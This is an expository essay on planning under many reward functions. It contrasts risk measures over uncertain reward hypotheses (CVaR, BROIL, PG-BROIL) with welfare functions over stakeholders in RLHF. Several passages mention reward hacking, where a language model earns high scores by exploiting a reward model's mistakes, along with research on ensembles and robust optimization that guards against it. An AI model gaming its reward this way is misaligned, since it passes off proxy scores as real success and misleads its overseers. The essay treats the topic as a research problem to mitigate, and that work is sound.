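# Risk measures over reward hypotheses and welfare functions over stakeholders

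## Two reasons for having many reward functions

In reinforcement learning, the designer gives an AI system a score to maximize instead of spelling out what it should do. The score comes from a *reward function*, a rule that assigns numbers to what the system does or brings about, with higher numbers for better results. There is often more than one candidate reward function. The designers may not know which one captures what they want, or the people the system affects may want different things, so that each would write a different one. Risk measures, long used in finance, deal with the first problem by condensing a spread of uncertain outcomes into one number. Welfare functions, from economics and moral philosophy, deal with the second by condensing how well many people fare into one number. The formulas overlap a great deal, so it is easy to apply one from the first problem to the second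 without noticing that the problem has changed.

### Policies, rewards and returns

A *policy* is a rule that gives a system an action, or probabilities over several actions, for each situation. A robot's policy maps positions to movements, and a chatbot's policy maps a prompt to probabilities over possible responses. The *return* of a policy is the total reward it collects over a run. Most environments involve chance, so researchers usually work with the expected return, which is the average over chance events. Below, "return" is short for expected return.

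*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives a small example. Alice, an engineer, programs a robot to reach a target, and she would like it to stay off the grass. One version of her reward function gives 1 for the target, 0.1 for each square of dirt and −0.2 for each square of grass. A route to the target over five squares of dirt returns 1.5, and a short cut over two squares of grass returns 0.6, so the robot takes the dirt.

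Evaluating a policy under one reward function gives one number, so comparing policies is trivial. Under ten reward functions, each policy has a list of ten numbers, and choosing the best policy requires a rule for comparing the lists, unless one policy scores at least as high as every other on all ten.

### One correct reward function that nobody is sure of

Alice tested her robot on dirt and grass and never thought about lava. Her reward function therefore gives no sensible guidance about lava, and a robot that follows it literally may drive straight in. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that the robot treat the written reward function as evidence about what Alice wants, interpreted in light of the terrain she had in mind when she wrote it. On terrain without lava, a reward function that punishes lava and one that ignores it produce the same behaviour, so the robot should regard the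 two as equally likely, whichever Alice wrote down. Suppose one candidate gives a square of lava 0 and another gives it −10. A route that crosses two squares of lava on its way to the target returns 1 under the first and −19 under the second.

Each such candidate is a *reward hypothesis*, and the probability that the designer or the system assigns to it is its *credence*. Credences can come from experience with earlier tasks, demonstrations by a person, or a written reward function like Alice's (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020, *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*). Infinitely many reward functions usually fit the same set of demonstrations. Even when the number of hypotheses is finite, it can be enormous. *AssistanceZero* (2025) describes an environment with about 10<sup>400</sup> possible settings of the reward. The paper belongs to a line of work on "assistance games",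 in which a human and an assistant pursue the same reward function but the assistant cannot observe its parameters. In a coding task, those parameters might be the tests that the finished program has to pass.

Alice and the robot share a goal in this situation, however many hypotheses there are. There is a fact about what Alice wants, and the robot doesn't know it but can get closer to it with more evidence. The robot can also ask her, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect follow-up questions to the designer to be a key part of any remedy.

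### Many people with different utilities

Even a robot that knows exactly what everybody wants would have many reward functions if people want different things. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* that most earlier work on assistance involved one human and one machine, while recommendation systems, self-driving cars and parole algorithms affect many people at once. No policy can perfectly match the preferences of all of them.

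A person's *utility* is a number for how good an outcome is for that person, or how good that person judges it to be. A *stakeholder* is anyone the system affects, together with their utility function. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) uses the word in this broad sense and includes small children and non-human animals, for whom others may have to speak. The *population share* of a utility function is the fraction of stakeholders who have it. It plays the same role in the calculations as credence does when the reward function is unknown.

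*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a hypothetical example that shows how little we can learn from the arithmetic. A company trains an assistant for college applicants on feedback from its customers, of whom perhaps 80% have high incomes. Most of them would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from low-income families, so the assistant learns to mention the grant less. Most users are slightly better off, but the poorer ones lose advice they needed to see how they could afford college.

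In a variant of the company's case, the assistant serves a single student, does not know the family's income, and has a credence of 0.8 that it is high. The weights are still 0.8 and 0.2, and the gains and losses can be the same too. But leaving out the grant is now a gamble with one student's prospects that will probably succeed, whereas in the company's case a fifth of the users lose for certain. The cases also differ in how much information helps. The assistant can resolve the single student's case by asking one question. Asking all of the company's customers identifies who is in each group, which helps if the assistant can answer each customer differently. If one policy has to treat them all alike, the company still has to decide which customers to disappoint, even if it knows everything about them.

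### Why language models raise both problems

The distinction matters more because engineers working with language models often don't know which of the two situations they are in. This uncertainty comes from how the reward function is made in *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces the method's roots to economics, philosophy and optimal control as well as recent machine learning. In RLHF, people first compare pairs of responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Engineers then fit a reward model, usually a neural network, whose scores predict the people's choices. Finally, they adjust the language model to produce responses with higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model they started with.

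Standard RLHF fits a single reward model to comparisons from many people, so nobody writes a reward function. According to Conitzer and colleagues, RLHF methods assume that the comparisons reflect a true reward function, apart from noise. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that the method therefore treats the people who make the comparisons as interchangeable, and treats conflicting answers from two of them as noisy readings of one quantity. In other words, standard RLHF assumes Alice's situation. But if the disagreement is real, fitting one reward model combines conflicting preferences into a collective one and fixes the trade-offs between them without making them explicit.

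*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) reports split votes on a substantial fraction of the comparisons in several recent datasets that record more than one judgment per comparison. The reason for a split is harder to establish. A seven-to-three vote could come from a hard question with one right answer, or from two groups that will never agree. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) lists error, ambiguous text, differences in interpretation and plural values as sources of disagreement. For plural preferences, it cites the PRISM study, whose 1,500 participants came from 75 countries. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) adds a possibility that fits neither case well, which is that some answers express no real preference. Such answers contain no preference to estimate or to treat fairly. The same paper observes that engineers usually train reward models to predict the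 majority's answer, so the score doesn't show whether a judgment was contested.

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's judgments but is not an input to the reward model, such as the judge's identity, a lapse of attention, or the criterion the judge was told to apply. They represent all of these with one unseen variable, which makes theorems easier to prove. It also shows how hard it can be to tell uncertainty from disagreement between people using the data alone.

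### One table, two readings

Consider three policies and ten columns of equal weight.

| Policy | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

On the first reading, the columns are reward hypotheses, each with a credence of 0.1. Each cell holds the return that the policy would earn if that hypothesis were correct. Only one hypothesis is correct, so nine of the ten numbers in each row describe outcomes that will never happen. Choosing A gives a nine-in-ten chance of getting 10 and a one-in-ten chance of getting 0, while choosing C gives 5 whichever hypothesis is correct.

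The columns can also represent a population of ten people, with each cell giving one person's utility. All ten utilities in a row occur together. Under A, nine people get 10 and the tenth gets 0, and everyone can know this beforehand. Under C, everyone gets 5.

The numbers are the same in both readings, so a formula that takes only the numbers and their weights must give the same answer both times. But only the second reading involves ten real parties. Person 10 can object to policy A, ask the others for compensation, or misreport her preferences in the hope of a better deal. In the first reading, hypothesis 10 is a guess about what one party wants, and if the guess is false, policy A's zero in that column harms nobody.

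The two simplest rules give different choices for the table. The row means are 9 for A, 6.7 for B and 5 for C, so a designer who maximizes the mean picks A. The row minimums are 0, 4 and 5, so a designer who maximizes the minimum picks C. Rules between these two can pick B. Conditional value at risk, which averages a chosen share of the worst cases, is one family of such rules for handling risk, and several welfare functions are similar rules for handling fairness.

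Researchers have applied both simple rules, the average and the worst case, to both reward hypotheses and people. For reward hypotheses, Brown and colleagues describe some methods that plan for the average and others that plan for the worst case. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that planning for the average is equivalent to planning with one averaged reward function, so the uncertainty they had computed no longer affects the decision. They instead had their robot plan for the worst of a sample of hypotheses, and in simulation it avoided lava that a robot taking the reward literally drove into. For people, Fickinger and colleagues give the sum of everyone's rewards as the utilitarian criterion and the minimum as the egalitarian one. With a fixed number of equally weighted people, the sum and the mean rank policies identically.

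So the formulas already existed for both hypotheses and stakeholders before anyone needed to transfer them from one to the other. It is still an open question whether a rule that suits one also suits the other and, if it does, whether that is for the same reason or by luck. An engineer who maximizes the mean over hypotheses can defend this as a good bet on behalf of one party, who stands to gain or lose by it. That defence is unavailable when nine people gain and a tenth loses. Conversely, someone who picks C out of caution about being wrong has not yet given nine people a reason to accept 5 when they could have had 10.

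A second question, more about the table than the rule, is how much somebody has already decided by the time the cells contain numbers. Somebody chose the columns, gave them equal weight, and decided where zero lies in each and that a 4 in one column means the same as a 4 in the next.

The choice of columns can matter more than the choice of rule. If column 10 is removed, policy A gives 10 in every remaining column. It then has the highest mean and the highest minimum, so the rule meant to protect the worst-off person selects the policy that leaves her with nothing. This happens whenever person 10 is not consulted. Conitzer and colleagues note that developers have so far used services such as Mechanical Turk and Upwork to recruit the people who give feedback. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the central welfare question about RLHF as *whose* preferences count.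 It warns that if the pooled labels come from an unrepresentative group of contractors, the resulting policy does not optimize society's preferences.

The same gap can occur when the columns are hypotheses. A robot that plans for the worst case is cautious only about the cases on its list. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that their method cannot be expected to perform well unless the robot initially gives some credence to the true reward function or one close to it.

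## Conditional value at risk over reward hypotheses

Of the three policies in the table, A has the highest mean and C has the highest minimum. A designer may want to give bad cases more weight than the mean does without letting the single worst case determine the choice. *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) does this by averaging only the worst cases, and the *tail fraction* q sets what share of cases to include. Here the cases are reward hypotheses, so q is a share of the total credence.

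### From value at risk to CVaR

An older measure, *value at risk*, is the highest return that a policy reaches or exceeds with probability at least 1 − q. At q = 0.2, policy B has a value at risk of 7, because it returns 7 with probability 0.9 and 4 otherwise. CVaR is the average return over the worst fraction q of outcomes. The worst fifth of B's row is the 4 in column 10 and one of the 7s, so B's CVaR is 5.5.

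For a smooth distribution, CVaR is simply the mean of all returns at or below the value at risk. That shortcut fails for a list of hypotheses. Every return in B's row is at or below 7, so the shortcut averages the whole row and gives 6.7. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2000), in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, developed a way of optimizing financial portfolios that rests on a formula without this defect:

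CVaR<sub>q</sub>(X) = max over s of [ s − (1/q) · E(s − X)<sub>+</sub> ]

X is the return, and E averages over the hypotheses by credence. The term (s − X)<sub>+</sub> is the shortfall of the return below a threshold s, or zero if there is none. For policy B at q = 0.2, so that 1/q = 5, four thresholds give:

| Threshold s | Average shortfall | s − 5 × average shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 4 |
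| 5 | 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 | 4.5 |
| 7 | 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 | 5.5 |
| 8 | 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.3 | 1.5 |

The maximum is 5.5, at s = 7. Raising s by one unit adds 1 and subtracts 1/q times the credence below s, so the total increases until that credence reaches q. The best threshold is therefore the value at risk, and the maximum is the CVaR. *Portfolio optimization with conditional value-at-risk objective and constraints* (Krokhmal, Palmquist and Uryasev, 2002) describes CVaR as in general a weighted average of the value at risk and the losses beyond it. For B, 7 and 4 each have a weight of one half.

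At q = 0.2, A and C both have a CVaR of 5, so B wins. C wins when q is below 0.15, and A wins when q is above about 0.23. At q = 1 CVaR is the mean, and as q approaches 0 it becomes the minimum. (Many papers state the level as α = 1 − q, so their 0.95 is a tail fraction of 0.05.)

### Why average the tail

Value at risk at q = 0.2 is 10 for A, 7 for B and 5 for C, so A ranks first. A would still rank first if the zero in column 10 were −1,000, because value at risk depends only on where the tail begins. Brown and colleagues consider this a serious fault when disasters are rare but possible.

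Value at risk can also penalize hedging. Let A′ be a copy of A with the zero in column 9 instead of column 10. At q = 0.15, both policies have a value at risk of 10. Suppose the robot tosses a fair coin before each run to choose between them. Its expected return is then 5 under hypotheses 9 and 10, and 10 under the others. This raises the worst case from 0 to 5 and CVaR from 3.3 to 5, but lowers the value at risk from 10 to 5.

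CVaR behaves better here because it is *convex* and *coherent*. Convexity means here that a mixture of policies never has a lower CVaR than the corresponding average of their separate CVaRs. Coherence means that CVaR meets a short list of conditions for a sensible risk measure, one of which is that the tail of a sum of two risky quantities is never worse than the sum of their tails. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) established coherence for distributions made of scenarios and finite samples, which is the kind that a list of reward hypotheses forms. Convexity also makes computation easier. Finding the policy with the best CVaR takes polynomial time, while finding the one with the best value at risk under uncertain rewards is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently.

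Ruan, Chen and Ho (2023), in *Risk-Averse MDPs under Reward Ambiguity*, prefer value at risk because it can be estimated more reliably from samples when the tail is fat. They also doubt that anyone knows the credences exactly, so they plan for the worst distribution within a set distance of the estimated one. They show that, for value at risk, this is equivalent to using the estimated distribution at an adjusted risk level. Their method outperformed that of Brown and colleagues on the mean and on value at risk at tail fractions of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.15, but these criteria did not include CVaR, which Brown and colleagues' method maximizes.

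### The reckless mean and the timid worst case

Brown and colleagues applied CVaR to reward hypotheses in *imitation learning*, where a system learns a task from demonstrations. Their examples are a self-driving car that detects an unfamiliar object in the road and a vacuuming robot that meets a floor pattern it has never seen. The car should slow down or change lanes, since a wrong guess could be fatal, but the robot can carry on. Maximizing the mean return is too reckless for the car, because it accepts a small chance of catastrophe for a modest gain. Planning for the worst case makes the robot avoid a harmless patch of red floor because it could conceivably be lava, and might make the car refuse ever to merge onto a busy highway.

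Most earlier work on safe imitation maximized the minimum return, a rule known as *maximin*. One example is Linear Programming Apprenticeship Learning (LPAL), which Syed, Bowling and Schapire introduced in 2008. LPAL assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as the colour of the cell a robot stands on, and compares the learner with the demonstrator under the least favourable weights. In the version that Brown and colleagues tested, weights could be positive or negative, with absolute values summing to at most 1. The least favourable weights put everything on the feature whose frequency differs most between learner and demonstrator. The learner's guaranteed margin over the demonstrator is then minus that difference, so it is at most zero, which the learner achieves by matching the demonstrator's frequencies exactly.

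So this version of maximin can never guarantee an improvement on the demonstrator. It also ignores how probable each reward function is, so even one that contradicts the demonstrations can determine the policy. CVaR weights each hypothesis by its credence. At q = 0.05, a hypothesis with a credence of one in a million makes up only 1/50,000 of the tail, though it could still matter if the loss under it were large enough.

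*Robust Policy Learning over Multiple Uncertainty Sets* (Xie, Sodhani and colleagues, 2022) adopted CVaR for the same reason in robotics, where the unknowns were mostly physical. In one task, a robot has to insert a peg of unknown size using a controller of unknown strength. A few movements reveal the strength but not the size, so the robot uses what it learns about the strength and stays cautious about the size. The same approach makes sense for reward hypotheses when a question or another demonstration can rule some of them out.

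### How BROIL works

Brown and colleagues' method, Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning (BROIL), starts with credences over reward functions. It scores each reward function by how probable the demonstrated actions would be if the demonstrator usually chose good actions under that function and sometimes made mistakes. Combining these scores with prior credences gives a *posterior*, the credences after seeing the demonstrations. A sampling procedure then draws, say, 2,000 reward functions from the posterior. Each gets a credence of 1/2,000, and more plausible kinds of reward appear more often in the sample.

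Describing a policy by its *state-action occupancy* makes the optimization easy. This is the expected number of times the policy takes each action in each state, with later times discounted. The policy's return under any reward function is the sum of occupancies times rewards, so it is linear in the occupancies. The total occupancy of each state must equal the probability of starting there plus the discounted expected number of later arrivals. Any non-negative occupancies that satisfy these equations correspond to a policy, whose probability of taking an action in a state is that action's occupancy divided by the state's total.

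The CVaR formula fits this description with one small change. For each hypothesis i, add a variable z<sub>i</sub> that must be at least zero and at least s minus the return under that hypothesis. Maximizing s − (1/q) Σ p<sub>i</sub>z<sub>i</sub>, where p<sub>i</sub> is the credence, pushes each z<sub>i</sub> down to the shortfall. The objective and constraints are now linear, so standard linear-programming software finds the occupancies and the threshold s together. Given a posterior, solving a grid with 3,600 states took about two minutes on a laptop. Computing the posterior is often harder, because each sampled reward function may require solving the planning problem again.

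The full objective blends CVaR with the mean:

λ · mean return + (1 − λ) · CVaR<sub>q</sub>

The objective depends only on the mean at λ = 1 and only on the tail at λ = 0. In the table at q = 0.2, B scores higher when λ is below about 0.18, and A scores higher above that. Brown and colleagues leave the choice of λ and q to the user, who is expected to know how much risk is acceptable in the application.

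### A factory and an ambiguous demonstration

In the first case study, a factory's machines age through four states of wear, and in each state the policy can replace parts or do nothing. Doing nothing has a low average cost, but the tail of its cost distribution grows longer as the machine ages. There are no demonstrations, so Brown and colleagues drew 2,000 reward functions from a prior. They set q to 0.01, which makes the tail the worst 20 samples. The policy with the best mean never replaces parts. With λ = 0, the policy sometimes replaces them in the second and third states and always does in the fourth. Intermediate values of λ give up a little mean return for a large improvement in the tail.

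In the second study, a robot must cross a grid of white and red cells to reach an exit. A single demonstration suggests that white is better than red and that leaving is good. It does not show what to do in the top right of the grid, where the shortest way out crosses red cells. Brown and colleagues took 2,000 samples from the posterior, set q = 0.05, and scored policies in two ways. The *absolute* objective uses the policy's return under each hypothesis. The *baseline regret* objective subtracts the demonstrator's return under the same hypothesis, so a policy scores well if it does better than the demonstrator.

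With λ = 0, the absolute policy took a short cut through a red cell, while the regret policy avoided red cells. A simplified example with two hypotheses shows why. Suppose the demonstrator crossed six white cells, and the robot can either do the same or cross one red and two white cells.

| | Long route, absolute | Short cut, absolute | Long route, minus demonstrator | Short cut, minus demonstrator |
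|---|---|---|---|---|
| White costs 1, red costs 5 | −6 | −7 | 0 | −1 |
| White costs 3, red costs 4 | −18 | −10 | 0 | +8 |

In absolute terms, the bad hypothesis is that every step carries a large penalty, and the short cut limits the total by taking fewer steps. Relative to the demonstrator, that hypothesis is harmless, because the demonstrator also incurs the large penalty on white cells. The only remaining risk is that red cells are much worse than white ones, so the long route is safer. Both policies are cautious and use the same credences and formula, but the zero point under each hypothesis differs between them, and that determines which hypotheses fall in the tail.

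LPAL also avoided red, but because it tried to match the demonstration exactly, its policy was partly random and did not always reach the exit quickly. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which does not account for risk, sometimes cut through red and sometimes moved away from the exit. BROIL beat both methods on mean and tail performance relative to the demonstrator. This is a fairly weak test, because the researchers scored every method on the posterior that BROIL had optimized for. The result shows that the optimization works and that the other methods were solving a different problem, but it can't show that the posterior was right. Brown and colleagues say that their method does not guarantee safety.

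### PG-BROIL and larger problems

Linear programming requires a finite list of states and known dynamics. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) introduces PG-BROIL, a method that removes both requirements. PG-BROIL runs the current policy, scores the same runs under every reward hypothesis, and finds the threshold s by trying each of the resulting returns. It then adjusts the policy to raise these returns, giving extra weight to hypotheses whose returns are at or below s. With λ = 0, only those hypotheses count, and their credences are multiplied by 1/q. The method needs more computation than ordinary policy-gradient training but no additional runs, which are often the most resource-intensive part.

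One of the tests shows how far the mean and the tail can diverge. A simulated robot can reach its goal faster by crossing a grey region, where the reward for entering is uncertain:

| Reward for entering | −500 | −40 | 0 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credence | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The mean is +5, so a robot that maximizes the mean drives straight through the region. At q = 0.1, the CVaR of the same gamble is −270. As Javed and colleagues lowered λ, the robot's path bent further around the region. But near λ = 0, where training concentrates on the tail, it became unstable, and the policy did worse on both the mean and CVaR than the one for λ = 0.2. Using another risk measure with a smoother formula did not help.

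Javed and colleagues also trained robots on a few comparisons between demonstrations. In TrashBot, a robot must collect rubbish and stay out of a grey border. In Reacher, an arm must reach a target while avoiding a region of uncertain reward that it never enters in the demonstrations. The table gives average results for PG-BROIL and four of the five methods it was compared with.

| Method | What it does | TrashBot: rubbish collected | TrashBot: steps in grey | Reacher: steps in uncertain region | Reacher: steps at target |
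|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | copies demonstrated actions | 3.4 | 2.7 | 11.3 | 39.9 |
| RAIL | avoids bad runs under one learned reward | 1.1 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 4.6 |
| PBRL | maximizes the best-fitting reward | 2.6 | 1.2 | 28.4 | 16.8 |
| Bayesian REX | maximizes the posterior mean reward | 1.6 | 1.2 | 13.5 | 94.5 |
| PG-BROIL | blends the mean with CVaR | 8.4 | 0.1 | 1.7 | 102.0 |

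The TrashBot result is more interesting because caution made the robot more active. The preferred demonstrations spent a lot of time on white floor, so the mean reward function rewarded being there about as much as picking up rubbish, and a robot maximizing it could do well by staying there. However, many individual hypotheses gave white floor a negative weight, and only collecting rubbish did well under all the hypotheses. RAIL also uses CVaR, but over the runs of a policy under a single learned reward, and its robot collected the least rubbish.

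In Reacher, PG-BROIL spent more time at the target than Bayesian REX, but the difference is small compared with the standard deviations of 60 and 70 over three training seeds. In a third test, the Atari game Boxing, PG-BROIL averaged a score of 23.9 and no rival exceeded 1.7. The TrashBot figures are for λ = 0.8 and the Boxing score is for λ = 0.3, the best values Javed and colleagues tried in each test. The Reacher figures are for λ = 0.15. A designer who doesn't know the true reward can't use it to score different values of λ and find the best one.

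### Research in 2025 and 2026

BROIL and PG-BROIL are now mainly of historical interest as algorithms, but the choice between mean, tail and worst case is still open. Some researchers have returned to the worst case because they have no probability distribution over rewards. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give this reason for choosing the option whose greatest possible loss is smallest over the set of reward functions that fit the feedback. They also use this minimized loss to measure how uninformative the feedback is for the task. If it is too large, the designer needs more feedback or must accept a weaker guarantee. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise defines reward-robust learning as the worst case over a set. In contrast, *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) keeps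 the posterior and applies CVaR while learning both the rewards and the dynamics.

How sensible a worst-case method is depends on which reward functions its set includes. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, include every reward function that has a given correlation r with the designer's imperfect one, measured on the behaviour of a trusted reference policy. The worst case over this set is r times the imperfect reward, minus √(1 − r²) times a penalty for departing from the reference policy. At r = 0.4, the value they used for a language-model task, the weights are 0.4 and 0.92. So r controls caution much as q does in CVaR, and someone has to choose it. Across five environments, their policies had better worst-case returns than those from an earlier method based on the same correlation idea. Liu and colleagues also think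 a very broad set may make policies overcautious, so where they can, they restrict the candidates to weighted sums of known features. This restriction helped when the test rewards were built from those features, but its advantage shrank when they used other features.

In language-model training, the hypotheses are often an *ensemble*, a handful of reward models trained separately on human comparisons. Ensembles are meant to prevent *reward hacking*, where the language model gets high scores by exploiting a reward model's mistakes. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) lists ensembles, cautious lower estimates and Bayesian approximations among the earlier remedies. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) adds calibrated uncertainty to the reward model and uses it to adjust the training updates, which reduced reward hacking in experiments on three datasets.

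Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that three common rules for ensembles are versions of one formula, the *entropic risk measure*:

−β · log E[e<sup>−X/β</sup>]

A large β gives the mean and a β near zero gives the minimum. If the scores follow a bell curve, the formula reduces to the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, which is the third rule. This assumption matters for policies like those in the table. At β = 2, the exact formula gives about 4.5 for A, 6.4 for B and 5 for C, so B wins. The variance rule gives 6.75 for A and 6.5 for B, so A wins, because variance counts deviations above and below the mean equally, and A's only large deviation is a loss. At smaller β, the variance rule can give a policy a value below its worst score.

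Hahami and colleagues use the same framework to explain why taking the minimum can do worse than taking the mean. The minimum depends only on the lowest score, which is a poor guide when the ensemble is small or its members make the same errors. They suggest CVaR for heavy-tailed rewards but do not test it, as their paper is theoretical.

CVaR already appears in language-model training, but usually over something other than reward hypotheses. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a risk-averse version of RLHF in which the tail is the worst-scoring share of sampled responses. The scores come from one learned reward model, as they did for RAIL's runs. Such training can make low-scoring responses rarer, but if the reward model is wrong, its errors affect the tail and the rest of the responses alike.

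## Welfare functions and the risk measures that match them

Most well-known welfare functions have a matching risk measure. In September 1970, the *Journal of Economic Theory* published an article on income inequality by Anthony Atkinson and another on risk by Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz. Gajdos and Weymark (2012), in *Introduction to inequality and risk*, explain that the two articles share a formal structure, so economists have been able to apply results from either subject to the other.

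### When the choice of rule does not matter

Both articles are about when one distribution is at least as good as another, whatever the exact rule. Suppose two distributions have the same mean. Every planner who dislikes inequality finds the first at least as good as the second if transfers from better-off to worse-off people can turn the second into the first, with no transfer larger than the gap between the two people. Economists call these *Pigou–Dalton transfers*. For gambles, the reverse operation is a *mean-preserving spread*, which shifts probability from the middle of the distribution to both ends. Every risk-averse investor dislikes such a spread.

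If the means differ, the planner can compare running totals of utility, starting with the worst-off person. Here are the totals for policies A, B and C, with each of the ten columns in the original table treated as one person.

| Policy | Worst-off person | Worst-off two | Worst-off three | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 | 20 | 90 |
| B | 4 | 11 | 18 | 67 |
| C | 5 | 10 | 15 | 50 |

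A policy with the highest total at every step would satisfy every planner who wants more utility and dislikes inequality. Here, C has the highest total for one person, B for two, and A for three or more, so sensible rules can disagree about which policy is best.

Dividing a running total by the number of people it covers gives a CVaR. For example, B's total of 11 for two people gives 5.5, its CVaR at q = 0.2. So the test compares CVaR at every q. Burgh and Melo (2026), in *Risk-Averse Welfare Maximization via Marginal Treatment Effects*, study a planner who decides whom to offer a benefit such as a college place or job training. They prove that any policy passing this test also ranks at least as high under a very broad class of risk measures. When the totals cross, the choice of risk measure determines how much average welfare the planner will give up to help the worst off.

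### The average, the worst-off and leximin

*Utilitarian* welfare, the sum or average of everyone's utilities, corresponds to the expected return, with population shares in place of credences. Rigobon (2023), in *From Utilitarian to Rawlsian Designs for Algorithmic Fairness*, makes the usual objection that a utilitarian will accept a large increase in the spread of utilities for a tiny increase in their mean.

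*Maximin* welfare is the utility of the worst-off person, and the matching risk measure is the worst-case return. Many researchers call maximin Rawlsian, after the philosopher John Rawls, whose "difference principle" permits inequalities only if they benefit the least advantaged most. The label is slightly inaccurate because, as Rigobon points out, Rawls put equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity ahead of this principle, and a minimum over utilities includes neither.

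Maximin also ignores everyone except the worst-off. Let C′ be a policy that gives person 10 a utility of 5, as C does, but gives the other nine people 9 each. Maximin ranks C and C′ equal, although nine people do much better under C′ and nobody does worse. *Leximin* breaks such ties by maximizing the welfare of the worst-off, then the second worst-off, then the third, and so on (Tsang and Shehadeh, 2022, *A Unified Framework for Analyzing and Optimizing a Class of Convex Fairness*). It ranks C′ above C because the second worst-off person does better under C′.

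Leximin is a complete ranking, but no formula can express it as a single score if utilities can take any value on a continuous scale. Suppose such a score existed for two people. For each number x, compare the distributions (x, x + 1) and (x, x + 2). The worse-off person has x in both, and the other person does better in the second, so the second must have a higher score. Each x therefore gives a gap on the number line between the two scores.

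Gaps for different values of x cannot overlap, because a distribution with a higher minimum must score higher. For example, every distribution with a minimum of 3.1 must score above every distribution with a minimum of 3. Each gap contains at least one fraction, and no two gaps share one, so there must be at least as many fractions as values of x. But x can be any real number, and there are more real numbers than whole numbers, while there are only as many fractions as whole numbers, so the score cannot exist.

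A designer can still apply leximin in stages, by maximizing the lowest utility, holding it there, and then maximizing the next lowest. But most training methods maximize a single number, so they can approach leximin only as a limit.

### Weights that depend on rank

Between the average and the minimum lies *rank-weighted welfare*, also called generalized Gini welfare. Sort the utilities from lowest, u<sub>(1)</sub>, to highest, u<sub>(n)</sub>, and take a weighted sum:

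a<sub>1</sub>u<sub>(1)</sub> + a<sub>2</sub>u<sub>(2)</sub> + … + a<sub>n</sub>u<sub>(n)</sub>

The weights add up to 1, and a worse-off person never has a smaller weight than a better-off person. Equal weights give the utilitarian average, and a weight of 1 on the worst-off person gives maximin. The standard Gini weights for ten people are 0.19 for the worst-off, 0.17 for the next, and so on down to 0.01 for the best-off. *Evaluating the Impact of Regulatory Policies on Social Welfare in Difference-in-Difference Settings* (2023) gives Gini-weighted welfare as the mean times one minus the Gini index, a measure of inequality. Policy A has a mean of 9 and a Gini index of 0.1, so its Gini welfare is 8.1.

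The *spectral risk measure*, which Carlo Acerbi introduced in 2002, is the financial counterpart of rank-weighted welfare. It weights every quantile of the distribution and never gives a worse quantile less weight than a better one. *SlideVaR* (2019) also describes value at risk and CVaR as weightings of quantiles. Value at risk violates Acerbi's condition because it puts all the weight on one quantile and none on the worse ones. CVaR spreads all the weight evenly over the tail. Applied to people, CVaR is therefore rank-weighted welfare with a weight of 1/q, relative to population share, on the worst-off fraction q and zero on everyone else. At q = 0.2 in a population of ten, each of the two worst-off people has a weight of 5 × 0.1 = 0.5.

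Policies A, B and C each give nine people equal utilities, so a rank-weighted rule's scores here depend only on w, the weight on person 10 under A and B. Policy A scores 10(1 − w), B scores 7 − 3w, and C scores 5 whatever w is. A is best when w is below 3/7, B when w is between 3/7 and 2/3, and C when w is above 2/3.

For CVaR, w is 0.1/q, or 1 if q is below 0.1, so the choice switches from C to B at q = 0.15 and from B to A at about q = 0.233. The standard Gini weights give w = 0.19, which puts A first by a wide margin. A planner who wants more caution can use the S-Gini family, which *(U,V)-Ordering and a Duality Theorem for Risk Aversion and Lorenz-type Orderings* (2011) describes as the most popular of its kind. In this table, its parameter ρ gives w = 1 − 0.9<sup>ρ</sup>, and ρ = 2 is the standard Gini. The choice switches from A to B when ρ rises above 5.3, and from B to C when it rises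 above 10.4.

The other rules of this type can also be built from CVaR. With four people, the Gini weights from worst-off to best-off are 7/16, 5/16, 3/16 and 1/16. A mixture of CVaRs gives exactly these weights if it puts 2/16 on q = 0.25, 4/16 on q = 0.5, 6/16 on q = 0.75 and 4/16 on q = 1. Burgh and Melo use a more general theorem from mathematical finance: any coherent risk measure that depends only on the distribution equals the lowest value in some set of such mixtures.

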